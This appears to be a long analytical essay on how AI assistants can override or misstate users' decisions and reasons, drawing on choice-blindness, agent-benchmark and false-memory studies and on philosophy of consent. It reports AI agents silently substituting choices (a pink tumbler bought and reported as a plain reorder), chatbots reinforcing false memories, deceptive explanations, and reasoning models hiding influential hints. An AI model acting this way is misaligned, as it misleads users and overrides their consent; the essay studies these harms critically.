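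Participants' ratings of the assistant don't establish whether they noticed the substitution. When asked on a seven-point scale how much it had questioned their decision, people gave an average rating of 2.57 after the substitution and 2.52 when it had simply obeyed. Ratings of how much it had tried to change their minds were similarly low. The other four groups' averages on the two questions ranged from 3.90 to 5.00. So the substitution felt like ordinary help, as one would expect if people missed it. But someone who saw the word "suspend" and assumed that the assistant had misunderstood would also say that it hadn't tried to change her mind. Covert detection is common in some swap experiments and could be common here.

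Only the seven people who got a true cancellation certainly noticed the change, because they had to ask for the cancellation. Researchers could test the rest by asking them what the letter told the startup, right after it was sent and before any question about preferences. People who say it canceled the investment missed the change, while those who answer correctly either accepted it or changed their minds. An earlier question about what they wanted would help show which.

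Yang also did not test whether people would defend the letter, since nobody asked these investors why they had suspended their investment. They might have given their own reasons, repeated something from the letter or realized that they had meant to cancel.

### Agents that buy and book

Scripted letters show how people respond to a substitution, but not how often assistants make one in ordinary use. Some evidence on that comes from agents that operate a phone. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 130 tasks, using a simulated iPhone with 3,051 records of its fictional owner's past activity. The requests omitted details, which the agent had to infer from those records or ask about.

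Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 91.6% of the required actions, but it got everything right for the user in only 47.7% of the tasks. It asked about fewer than half of the details it could learn only by asking. Most of the failures the researchers describe are bad guesses about something the user left open. For example, one agent told to book a ride "with friends" assumed a group of no more than four when there were five.

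Another case is closer to a swap. The user asked to reorder an insulated tumbler. The records showed that the old one was cream, and the user would also have accepted black. In its reasoning, the agent noted that cream might be out of stock and that the page had a pink one, "Rose Quartz", selected. It bought the pink one and told the user it had reordered the tumbler, without mentioning the color.

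Agents also matched the user's wishes less often when an instruction contradicted the user's past habits, such as when someone who normally takes the cheapest ride asked for a premium one. This resembles what happened to Yang's executive, although the result comes from only 11 tasks.

A final approval screen is now the usual safeguard for purchases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, describes a payment system that OpenAI launched in November 2026 for its personal agents, called Dots. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The tumbler's owner could catch the mistake here if the screen showed the color and she looked at it. If she approved the purchase without noticing, the system would record her approval. That record would be accurate about what she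 approved, but the approval alone would not show that she had asked for something else.

Even this approval step may be temporary. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa expects most agent purchases to need a person's approval "at first". Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI wants agents to have more control. Constantin writes that it expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A spending limit can prevent an expensive mistake, but it would not stop an agent from buying a tumbler in the wrong color.

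In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then struck 186 deals with one another without asking for approval. One person ended up with a snowboard identical to the one they already owned. In parallel versions of the market, some people had a weaker model, which got worse prices, selling one broken bicycle for $38 when the stronger model got $65 for it. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at about 4, the midpoint of a seven-point scale. These agents hadn't replaced anyone's decision, but the result suggests that people reviewing a finished deal can easily overlook what a better agent would have got them.

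An assistant can also change a document by mistake. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models edit a document and then reverse the edit, which should restore the original. For instance, a model would split an accounting ledger into categories and then merge it again. After ten round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted a quarter of the content on average. Newer models may do better, as they may in Yang's tests. A user who finds the wrong figure in a contract can't tell whether the assistant overrode her decision or made a mistake. The two need different remedies, because developers can train an assistant to announce its deliberate changes but not errors it hasn't detected.

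### Asking before acting

*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) points out that people have to notice an AI's choice before they can judge or undo it. Yang's experiment supports this. A single clear objection would have produced the right letter, but only seven of the 60 people got the right letter by objecting.

The most direct remedy is for the assistant to ask before it interferes. In Yang's consent condition, the assistant asked people whether they wanted to hear its view or go ahead without it. Of 61 people, 37 chose to listen. Every letter sent was a true cancellation, but only 60.7% of people sent one, compared with 88.3% when the assistant just obeyed.

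Some of that drop may be a benefit, because people who no longer want to cancel are better off not sending a cancellation. Of the people who listened, 67.6% ended up wanting suspension, compared with 41.7% of those who went straight ahead, which was close to the baseline. But people chose whether to listen, so the listeners may have been less certain from the start. The assistant's first reply in this condition also contained no draft, and some people may have dropped out because of the extra step. Yang recommends keeping such questions for decisions with high enough stakes.

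Ning and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. When they had Claude Sonnet 5 ask its questions before starting a task, its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But it also asked more than one question per task, up from about one every four tasks, and over half of the information it requested was unnecessary or repeated. A user who gets so many needless questions may start answering them without much thought.

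### Stating the change outside the document

Yang proposes that when an assistant departs materially from the decision it was given, it should say so outside the document and get explicit approval. For example, a line above the suspension letter could read "You asked to cancel. This letter suspends the investment instead." The user then doesn't have to spot the change in the letter and can reject it without arguing.

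*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) shows what a record of a changed decision could contain. In its example, a junior lawyer working with an AI assistant approves a contract clause that caps liability at 12 months of fees, and a partner raises the cap to 24 months. The log includes the old and new terms, the partner's reason, and a field marking that the original intent was not preserved, which distinguishes a new decision from a better wording of the old one. A human made the change in this example, but the same field could mark changes made by an assistant.

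Research on programmers gives some reason to expect that a notice would help. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. People readily found faults that made a check fail visibly, but when the code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and were still highly confident. One person in the researchers' earlier interviews said they rarely looked closely at an agent's work unless something had failed. Like a failed check, a line above the letter would give the user a reason to look.

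The weakness is that something has to supply the notice, and the agent that bought the pink tumbler had the relevant fact but didn't pass it on. A second model could compare each letter with the user's instruction, but Glassman and colleagues warn that such a checker also makes errors. It would still catch some substitutions, and would be more useful without access to the old conversations that misled the first model.

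### Showing differences in meaning

A preview could instead show the user what has changed and let her judge. Ordinary change-tracking does this poorly because it compares words. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of revision tools, gives the example of a writer who cuts "went on to" and replaces "conduct" with "performed". A word-matching tool marks the whole phrase as one deletion, while a tool that aligns words by meaning pairs "conduct" with "performed". Replacing "cancel" with "suspend" in a letter to a startup changes the decision, even though a thorough rewrite of the letter may change nothing important.

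When the assistant writes the letter from scratch, there is no earlier draft to compare it with. The preview would have to compare the letter's effect with the instruction, perhaps by showing "withdraw all $10,000" beside "keep the investment pending". Yang suggests this kind of comparison but did not test one.

Better displays do not always lead to better checking. In the last of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who used a new interface to look for errors in an agent's answers to questions became more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. They had to work out whether an answer was correct, which is harder than checking a letter against one's own instruction, so a preview of the suspension letter might work better if people read it.

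Some designs involve the user earlier. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent that stops when it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps, so the user can correct it. In a study with 16 people, users caught errors that the researchers think a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. Users of an earlier version found very fine steps tedious, so the agent groups minor operations. One stop would be enough for the investor, at the point where the letter could end the investment or suspend it.

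Asking for approval at the end can't fully replace consulting people about choices along the way. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes people supervising an agent that asked for confirmation before placing an order. They were still frustrated when it had chosen among several valid options without asking them. Watching the agent work also made them less aware of the rest of the page, because they concentrated on the path it took.

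A follow-up to Yang's experiment could use the same suspension letter with a plain notice of the change above it. If far fewer people sent the letter, many of the original 45 had probably missed the change, and the notice would be worth adding. If about as many sent it, most of the original 45 had probably been content to suspend, although some people in the follow-up might have skipped the notice too.

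## When AI tells people what they chose and why

In Yang's experiment, people saw the wrong letter soon after deciding to cancel, so they could check it against a fresh memory. But people can ask assistants about decisions they made long ago. Suppose the employee opens her pension account a year later and asks, "Why did I choose fund B?" The assistant answers that she preferred its lower fees. She had asked for fund A because a colleague had chosen it, but the assistant's answer matches the form on file.

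To find out whether she would come to hold this reason, researchers would need to swap or steer people's choices, give them a reason written by an AI, and check later whether they still held it. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have done all three. Wu's study of chatbot answers comes closest, because its 50 participants read in a heading that they had selected an answer they had rejected. But they wrote their own justifications, and Wu told them about the swaps once they had finished.

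In a direct test, researchers could assign the reasons at random. After the same swap, the assistant would tell half of the participants that they had chosen fund B for its low fees, and the other half that they had chosen it for its ethical investments. A week later, the researchers would ask everyone why they had picked their fund. If the first half mentioned fees much more often, the assistant's message would be the likely cause, since both halves would have started with similar preferences. The researchers could then offer participants a new choice between two savings accounts, and afterwards show them the log of their original instruction.

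Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence is indirect. Studies have tested whether people accept a machine's account of their attitudes, memories or personality, and whether an AI's explanation makes a false claim more believable.

### How a model writes a reason it has no record of

A language model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned in training and the text it is given. That text includes the question and any notes or files the assistant has retrieved. If it includes the employee's instruction to file fund A, the model can quote the instruction and point out the mistake. If it includes only the name of the fund on file, the model can still write a fluent answer, because it has learned many reasons why people choose pension funds. It can do this without first looking for the instruction or disclosing that it found no record of her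 reasons. Developers can build an assistant that looks first and discloses when it finds no record, but the employee can't tell from the wording of an answer whether they have.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own choices by relying on what seems plausible. An AI assistant explains a person's choice in much the same way but with less information, since it has only what the person told it or what it can infer from their records.

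She might instead ask why the assistant filed fund B. The answer may be no more reliable, even though this question is about the model's own work. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that a model's explanation typically gives evidence for its answer and does not necessarily describe how the model arrived at it. "Fund B has lower fees" could be true and a good argument for fund B, yet have nothing to do with why the assistant filed it. Many models also write step-by-step reasoning before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite evidence that this reasoning does not faithfully represent the model's computations either.

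Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured the problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left it out of its written reasoning 75% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 61% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may disclose more. But an assistant that did the same could file fund B because of a stored complaint about bank charges, then leave the complaint out of its explanation to the employee.

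### Explaining what a machine found in one's brain

Several members of the Lund group helped test how people respond when a machine tells them what they think. In *Emulating future neurotechnology using magic*, Olson, Cyr and colleagues (2023) used techniques from stage magic to convince 59 people that a sham machine could detect their preferences, mistakes and deep-seated attitudes. The machine told each person, at random, that their brain had a positive or a negative attitude toward charity.

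Around 80% of the participants in each group came up with reasons for the result. Those told that they felt positively about charity did not do so noticeably more often, which suggests that people were not accepting only flattering feedback. The feedback also shifted the attitudes people reported in the direction the machine had given, but it did not affect how they behaved when they had a chance to donate.

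People may have adopted the attitude only in conversation. It may also be that a feeling about charity has little influence on a donation, which also depends on how much money someone has and what they usually give. With 59 participants, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect.

Olson's participants had no memory that could directly contradict the machine, because nobody remembers what attitude their brain holds. The employee once knew that she had chosen fund A, so she might resist the assistant's account more than they resisted the machine's. But the assistant did file her form, which gives her a better reason to believe what it says about her choice. It also gives her a reason for the choice, whereas Olson's participants had to come up with their own.

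### Chatbots that create false memories

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot could change what people remember. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Some of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false information. One of those five was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

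One group answered these questions in a written survey, and another answered them for a "police chatbot" that followed a script. For a third group, a language model also responded to each answer, and it was instructed to agree with the answer and reinforce it. When someone answered yes to the question about the camera, the model told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. A control group had no interview. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

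| Interview | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed people's answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

(The paper sometimes describes 36.4% as the share of users who were misled, but it is an average of 1.82 false memories out of a possible five.)

The scripted chatbot did not reliably lead to more errors than the survey, so talking to a chatbot was probably not enough to cause the additional errors. The confirmation seems to have mattered more. An assistant might give similar confirmation if the employee says, "I suppose it was the fees," and it replies that she has always been careful about costs.

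The false memories from the confirming chatbot lasted the week, but the gap between its group and the control group shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the control group made more errors the second time. People were also much less confident in false memories than in true ones. After a week, average confidence in the confirming chatbot's group was 1.12 for false memories and 2.16 for true ones. These averages may exaggerate the difference if they count people with no false memories as having no confidence in them.

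The employee's assistant gives her a short statement rather than an interview, and a second experiment suggests that this difference could matter. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting. Some then read an AI summary of the article, others discussed it with a GPT-4o chatbot, and a control group did neither. For half of the people who read a summary or used the chatbot, the AI mixed in false information. The misleading chatbot produced significantly more false memories of the article than the misleading summary did.

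The researchers write in their abstract that the misleading summary also increased false memories. But Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It also tested people immediately, on facts that had no personal importance to them. In related work from the MIT Media Lab, people viewed photographs and then saw AI-generated videos based on altered versions of them. These people had about twice as many false recollections as a control group.

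Unlike the two memory experiments with chatbots, the study by Zindulka and colleagues tested what people remember about their own actions. Participants developed ideas with or without a chatbot. A week later, the researchers showed them sentences that included some new ones about problems they had worked on. Participants said they remembered working on 39% of the new sentences, even though each contained a distinctive name that should have made it easier to reject, such as "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp" in a proposal to clean the oceans. The researchers only asked whether people remembered the sentences, so an assistant that tells someone "you wrote this" might get even more agreement.

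People's confidence was also a poor guide to where their ideas had come from. They were far less accurate about the source of chatbot ideas they had put into their own words than about the source of ideas that were entirely theirs, but their average confidence was only slightly lower, at about 80 out of 100 compared with 85.

### Explanations that make false answers more convincing

The employee may find an assistant's claim that she chose fund B more believable if it comes with a reason. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. In the group's earlier paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), participants rated the accuracy of statements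 with feedback from an AI, and learned at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive.

Kim and colleagues found that explanations can mislead people even when nobody designs them to deceive. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta, varying whether each answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation or links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident in their own final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

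People relied less on wrong answers when the answers included links to sources or explanations that contradicted themselves. For the pension, the equivalent of a source would be a link to the employee's original instruction. An assistant that says "you preferred the lower fees" without that link gives her only an explanation, which is what made people trust Theta's mistakes.

Learning that an assistant is unreliable only partly protects people from being persuaded by it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered science questions with an AI that sometimes argued for false answers. When outside feedback showed them how the AI had performed, its record affected how persuasive it was. But after it had been wrong four times in a row, it still persuaded them 61% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may have been unsure of their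 own answers. The employee may be surer of why she chose her pension fund than of her answer to a science question, at least in the first few weeks.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) comes closest to separating the effect of a reason from the effect of an answer. Its participants made moral decisions after seeing the answers of other people, of an AI, or of an AI that also gave its reasoning. Those who saw other people's answers often agreed aloud but later answered differently on a private form, so they had probably been going along with the group. The AI's answers had little influence by themselves, and participants called it a "soulless machine". When the AI also gave reasons, participants changed their judgments, described it as unbiased, and were more satisfied with their answers than the other participants were.

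The researchers conclude that the people who saw the AI's reasoning had really changed their minds. That may have been sensible, because a good argument is a good reason to revise a moral judgment, whoever makes it. Similarly, the argument that fund B has low fees could persuade the employee to keep it. But that argument doesn't show that she chose a fund last year because of low fees, and she may confuse a reason to keep fund B now with her reason for choosing a fund then.

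### Summaries of what other people think

Shopping sites now use AI to summarize customer reviews, and researchers can compare these summaries with the originals. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, language models changed the sentiment of the reviews they summarized in 26.5% of cases. The researchers asked 70 people to read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, and in 52% after reading the original.

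The difference is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 60% more likely, although the university describes it as 32% more likely. This result does not apply to ordinary summaries, because the researchers picked examples in which the AI had drastically changed the framing, for instance from negative to positive. People also only said what they would buy. The models were mostly small, and the one commercial model, GPT-3.5-turbo, was several years old when the researchers presented their work in December 2025.

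A larger experiment suggests that the timing of the summary matters. For *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, and again after seeing an AI summary and after seeing four customer reviews. Half saw the summary before the reviews, and half saw it after. The researchers had edited Amazon's real summaries by hand to make positive and negative versions that covered the same features.

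The summaries shifted people's opinions of the products by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Using a model, the researchers estimated the shift at about 0.9 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and people sided more with the reviews when the two conflicted.

Wang and colleagues also argue that people underestimated the summaries' influence, because they rated the reviews as more helpful even when the summary had influenced them more. This is fairly weak evidence, since someone can find a source unhelpful and still know that it influenced them.

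These people were forming an opinion of a product, not reconstructing a decision of their own. If order affects memories in the same way, an assistant should ask the employee why she thinks she chose her fund before it offers a reason. The experiment also suggests that her original words could correct a false summary, even if she read the summary first.

### Descriptions that people reject

People do object when an AI describes them wrongly. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports what users of AI companions say about the chatbots' memories of them. One had to correct an invented romantic backstory for a fictional character, telling the AI, "That episode does not exist." Another complained that the AI always treated them as introverted, although they were sometimes outgoing. A third had often confided in the AI, and it had inferred that they wanted a listener, not advice. "I do not need him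 to be a listener," this person said.

These users could tell something was wrong because they saw the AI keep acting on the mistake, but a false reason for a pension choice may never come up unless the employee asks about it. The interviews also can't show how many false memories people failed to notice.

People can object more strongly when an AI writes in their voice. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), people wrote about their thoughts and an AI rewrote them more positively in the first person, a technique borrowed from therapy. One participant said the AI was "twisting my words", and another felt it was "speaking as me". Many treated the new text as advice from an outsider even though it used "I", and one said they didn't care what an AI thought "because it doesn't think".

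This is some of the best evidence against the worry that people will adopt whatever reason an AI writes for them. But the participants were reading about their own feelings, could compare the rewrite with the original text, and could hardly miss the change in tone. A false reason for a mundane choice, such as "You preferred the lower fees", may be easier to accept because few people would feel that it misrepresents who they are.

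People were more receptive when an AI showed them evidence. The system in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) inferred people's traits from records of their behavior at work and gave examples. One participant decided "the AI was right" about how talkative they were. Others accepted part of the description. One agreed they dominated conversations but said directing the discussion was part of their job, and another accepted "humorous" but not "teasing". In 99 of 411 ratings (24%), people looked for middle ground between their own score and the AI's.

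People can be wrong about their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as the main factor in whether they wanted AI help with an email, but urgency did not predict their choices at all. The researchers suggest that people named it because urgent emails are easier to remember and because being short of time sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. An assistant that disagrees with a user about why she did something may therefore be right, if it has a record of what she did. The danger is that it will give an account without such a record, or rely on an outdated one, like the earlier conversations that led models to refuse users' requests in *When History Overrides Intent*.

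### Whether people hold these reasons as their own

The table applies the four tests of sincere endorsement to these results. In most of the studies, people adopted a belief, a memory or a description rather than a reason for a past choice, so even a "yes" is only indirect evidence about the employee.

| Study | Repeated later, unprompted | Guided further choices | Held with normal confidence | Kept after learning its origin |
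|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | Not shown | No, donations did not change | Not shown | Not shown |
| Chan and colleagues | Partly, after a week but in answer to direct questions | Not shown | No, lower than for true memories | Not shown |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | No, tested immediately | Not shown | No, lowest in the misled group | Not shown |
| Zindulka and colleagues | Partly, after a week but in answer to direct questions | Not shown | Nearly | Not shown |
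| Danry and colleagues | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Kim and colleagues | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, for the answer | Not shown |
| *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Partly, some persuasion survived a record of errors |
| *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* | Partly, in private answers | Not shown | Probably, since satisfaction was higher | Partly, people knew an AI had given the reasons |
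| UC San Diego | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Wang and colleagues | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| *Rewriting the Self* | Not shown | Not shown | No, many people disowned the text | No, many treated it as the AI's advice |
| *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, for some people who saw the evidence |

The second column, on further choices, has the fewest results, and the only clear one is negative. The sham machine changed what people said about charity but not what they gave. Purchase intentions shifted after people read AI summaries, but that was a response to the summary itself. A further choice would be something like picking a different product a week later, when the summary is no longer available.

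The fourth test needs some care, because participants in nearly all of these studies knew that a machine was the source. Olson's participants knew that the machine had told them about their attitude to charity, but not that it had picked the attitude at random. The people who accepted an AI's description of their behavior at work also knew its source, but they had good reason to keep the description because they had seen examples that supported it. Danry's group told participants about the deception at the end of the experiment. Asking them to rate the same statements again afterward would be a simple way to run the test properly.

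## Whether defending a decision shows consent to it

People can sincerely explain decisions they did not make, so a sincere explanation does not prove that they consented. Suppose fund B performs badly, and the employee complains that she never agreed to it. Her pension provider finds a recorded call from the year before, in which she sounded sincere when she told an adviser that she had picked B for its lower fees. The provider argues that she must have consented to B because she could explain why she wanted it, but she could have given the same explanation without having chosen B.

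### The argument and its premises

The argument against relying on the recording has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Consent authorizes a particular option. By choosing fund A, the employee allowed the assistant to file A.
2. People defend swapped options much as they defend options they chose.
3. An observation is strong evidence for a claim only if it would be much less likely were the claim false.
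4. So the employee's later defense of fund B is weak evidence that she consented to it.

Consent is usually this specific. A patient who agrees to surgery on her left knee has not agreed to surgery on the right one, even if both knees need it. People can also consent to a range of options. If the employee had told the assistant to pick any cheap fund instead of naming fund A, her instruction might have covered fund B.

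The swap experiments give a rough idea of how weak the evidence is. In McLaughlin and Somerville's pension experiment, people let between 62.8% and 71.5% of swaps pass. If everyone who chose fund B would defend it when asked, a defense of B is only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as likely from someone who chose B as from someone who chose A and had it swapped. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.15 for the 2005 face experiment and 2.4 for the political survey on tablets, in which people corrected more of the false answers.

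How much the call should affect the provider's confidence depends on what else it knows. If assistants file the wrong fund for one customer in 100, then before hearing the call, the provider can be 99% sure that she chose B. A ratio of 1.5 raises that to only 99.3%. If the provider's other records make A and B equally likely, the call raises the probability of B from 50% to 60%. If a reliable log shows that she typed "fund A", what she said a year later doesn't change that.

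The argument therefore shows that the provider should look for her original instruction. It doesn't show that she withheld consent, or that customers in general did not choose the funds they hold.

The details of an explanation are sometimes better evidence of what someone chose than the fact that they gave an explanation. Few people in the pension experiment defended a swapped fund with details that contradicted their original choice, so an employee who volunteers a fact that is true only of fund B is more likely to have chosen B. This evidence is weaker when an AI supplies the rationale, because once the assistant has told her about B's lower fees, she can mention them whether or not she chose B.

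### If she has come to accept the fund

The provider could concede that she chose A but reply that she has since accepted B. People can ratify a decision that someone else made for them, and ratification is a kind of consent. Some philosophers interpret choice blindness as a change of mind. On their view, people who defend a swapped option do want it, because they believe they chose it, and are wrong only in thinking that they wanted it all along. The repeat-choice experiment with faces and the week-long shift in political attitudes support this interpretation.

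So the employee may well have preferred B when she spoke to the adviser, but she was not deciding whether to accept a change, because she didn't know there had been one. American agency law has a similar rule. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), ratification generally does not bind people who were unaware of the material facts, and the most important fact here is that she had asked for A.

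If an uninformed defense counted as ratification, an assistant could also get consent to almost anything by doing it first and asking the person for reasons afterward. It would be treating the person's preference as permission for the act that helped create it.

The reply is right that she can still consent to B. The provider could tell her, "You asked for A and we filed B. Would you like to keep B?" If it also offers her a free way back to A, a yes would be new consent and would cover her contributions from then on. It would cover the past year only if she knowingly accepted that too. Most people who sent a substituted letter in Yang's experiment later said they wanted what it announced, but nobody had pointed out the change to them.

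### If lower fees are a good reason

Low fees may be a good reason for the employee to hold fund B, however she came to hold it. Someone who joined a gym to impress a friend can truthfully say that going is good for her health, and this can justify the membership even though it played no part in her joining. The employee is not foolish to cite B's fees if they really are lower, and she may even be wise to stay in the fund.

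This argument supports her judgment, but it doesn't show that she consented. A dealer can't sell a woman's car without asking her, even if she has excellent reasons to sell it. If good reasons were enough, the assistant would not have needed her instruction.

The same distinction applies when the assistant files the right fund with the wrong reason. If she picked A because her colleague did, and the assistant filed A with a note that she prefers lower fees, she has still consented to A, because she chose it. But if the assistant relies on that note next year to move her savings to a cheaper fund, it will be acting on a preference she never expressed, and her consent to A does not cover the move.

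### If she noticed and said nothing

Many people who did not object to a swap in the Tübingen experiments had noticed it, so perhaps the employee saw that the form named fund B and did not object either. If she knew about the change and decided to keep B, she consented to it, even if she never told anyone.

People can notice a swap without agreeing to it, for instance because they assume the mistake was their own. The philosopher A. John Simmons, writing about political obligation in the 1970s, argued that silence counts as consent only if people know that their agreement is at issue, have a reasonable time and an easy way to object, and face no severe penalty for objecting. A confirmation screen would come fairly close to meeting these conditions if it asked the employee to approve fund B and gave her a month to change it, but not if it just showed the fund's name in small type above a "Done"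 button.

This reply also weakens the provider's own evidence. If people who know they chose A will still give reasons for B to get through a conversation, their reasons are even weaker evidence of what they chose. The provider might be able to rely on her silence if that silence met Simmons's conditions, but the recording would add little.

### Whose reason it is

If the employee does decide to keep fund B, it matters whether the reason she acts on is her own. In his influential paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that people make a desire their own by endorsing it on reflection. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One wants the craving not to move him to act, so when he gives in, he acts against his own will. The other is glad to have the craving.

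Frankfurt wrote about desires, but the idea extends to reasons. If the employee asks herself whether she wants low fees to guide her savings, she will probably say yes without hesitation. Frankfurt thought it didn't matter how someone came to identify with a desire, so by his standard the reason is now hers.

John Christman disagreed about the role of a desire's history. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he argued that a desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist how it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to the process. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, without self-deception or anything else that inhibits it. In later work, he asked whether she would feel alienated from the attitude after considering how it arose.

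Suppose the employee reads the log and learns where the reason came from. She might say, "I only started caring about fees because you told me I did," and reject the idea. Her attitude would then fail Christman's test, even though it passed Frankfurt's before she read the log.

But if the assistant got the idea from a complaint she once made about bank charges, she may think it understood her well and keep caring about fees. Her concern for fees would then pass both tests, although it still would not explain her original choice.

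Frankfurt's test would count a desire as someone's own even if a skilled manipulator had given them both the desire and the inclination to endorse it. Giving someone a desire for low fees would not take much skill, because almost everyone approves of low fees. Christman's test may instead exclude too much. People pick up many convictions from parents, friends and chance, and could disown a good one out of embarrassment about its source. The employee might be embarrassed that she chose A only because a colleague did, but it was still her choice.

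Christman's test is unusually practical for AI-supplied rationales. Nobody can reconstruct the history of most attitudes, but an assistant can log the reasons it supplies, and the provider can show the user that log and ask what she thinks. The autocomplete experiments told writers about the assistant's bias, but not which of their ideas had come from the assistant.

### The benefits of confabulation

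The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argued in *Stranger than Fiction* (2018) that giving a false reason for a choice is often no worse for people than giving none. People who don't know what caused a choice usually don't realize it, so they can't admit it or give a better explanation. Giving a reason lets them see themselves as competent and largely coherent agents. A shopper who learned that she had chosen her stockings because of their position on a table would have a truer explanation, but it would do less to help her see herself that way.

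Reasons also give other people something to respond to. If the employee says she holds B for its fees, a colleague can warn her that B charges a penalty for leaving early, and she may look into it. If she says she has no idea why she holds B, the conversation will probably end there.

Bortolotti accepts that confabulation has drawbacks. It can lead to further unfounded beliefs, for example. The employee might conclude that she is careful with money and not bother to compare fees next time. Looking for reasons can also make people worse at predicting what they will do. In a 1984 study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, people who assessed their romantic relationships without giving reasons predicted the future of those relationships better than people who had to give reasons.

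Bortolotti's defense applies less well to a reason that an assistant supplies. The defense depends on people having no better explanation available, but an assistant with a log can offer one: "You asked for fund A and didn't say why." Without a log, the assistant can list some reasons for holding B and add that it doesn't know whether any of them was the user's. She could still discuss the fund with her colleague, and would be less likely to form a false memory.

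### Persuasion, nudges and manipulation

Another approach is to judge the influence itself, by asking whether it would still work if the person knew about it. This test helps distinguish manipulation from persuasion and nudging. A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them or altering the financial incentives much. A common example is a default, an option that applies unless the person picks another.

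| Influence | Pension version | If the employee knew about it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The assistant argues for B and shows her the fees | The argument would be just as good |
| Nudge | The form has B selected in advance, and she can change it | She would probably still be more likely to take B |
| Manipulation | The assistant files B and tells her she preferred its fees | She would know she had asked for A, so the claim should lose its force |

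The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark", which would make them more like manipulation. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Some participants were given a nudge without explanation, while others also saw a message disclosing something about it, such as its purpose.

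Disclosed nudges changed behavior slightly more than covert ones did, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no clear effect on people's intentions or on how they perceived the nudge and whoever was behind it.

The small advantage for disclosed nudges may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, although a third raised it to 0.40. It also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues used only studies that included a group without a nudge. In preregistered studies, the difference was only 0.04. Some disclosures also asked people to help the researchers, which may have made them more willing to comply.

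The results still count against Bovens's suggestion, at least for defaults, which accounted for 88% of them. But only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or an online experiment, and most had low stakes or none. People may examine a default more carefully when it will affect their retirement.

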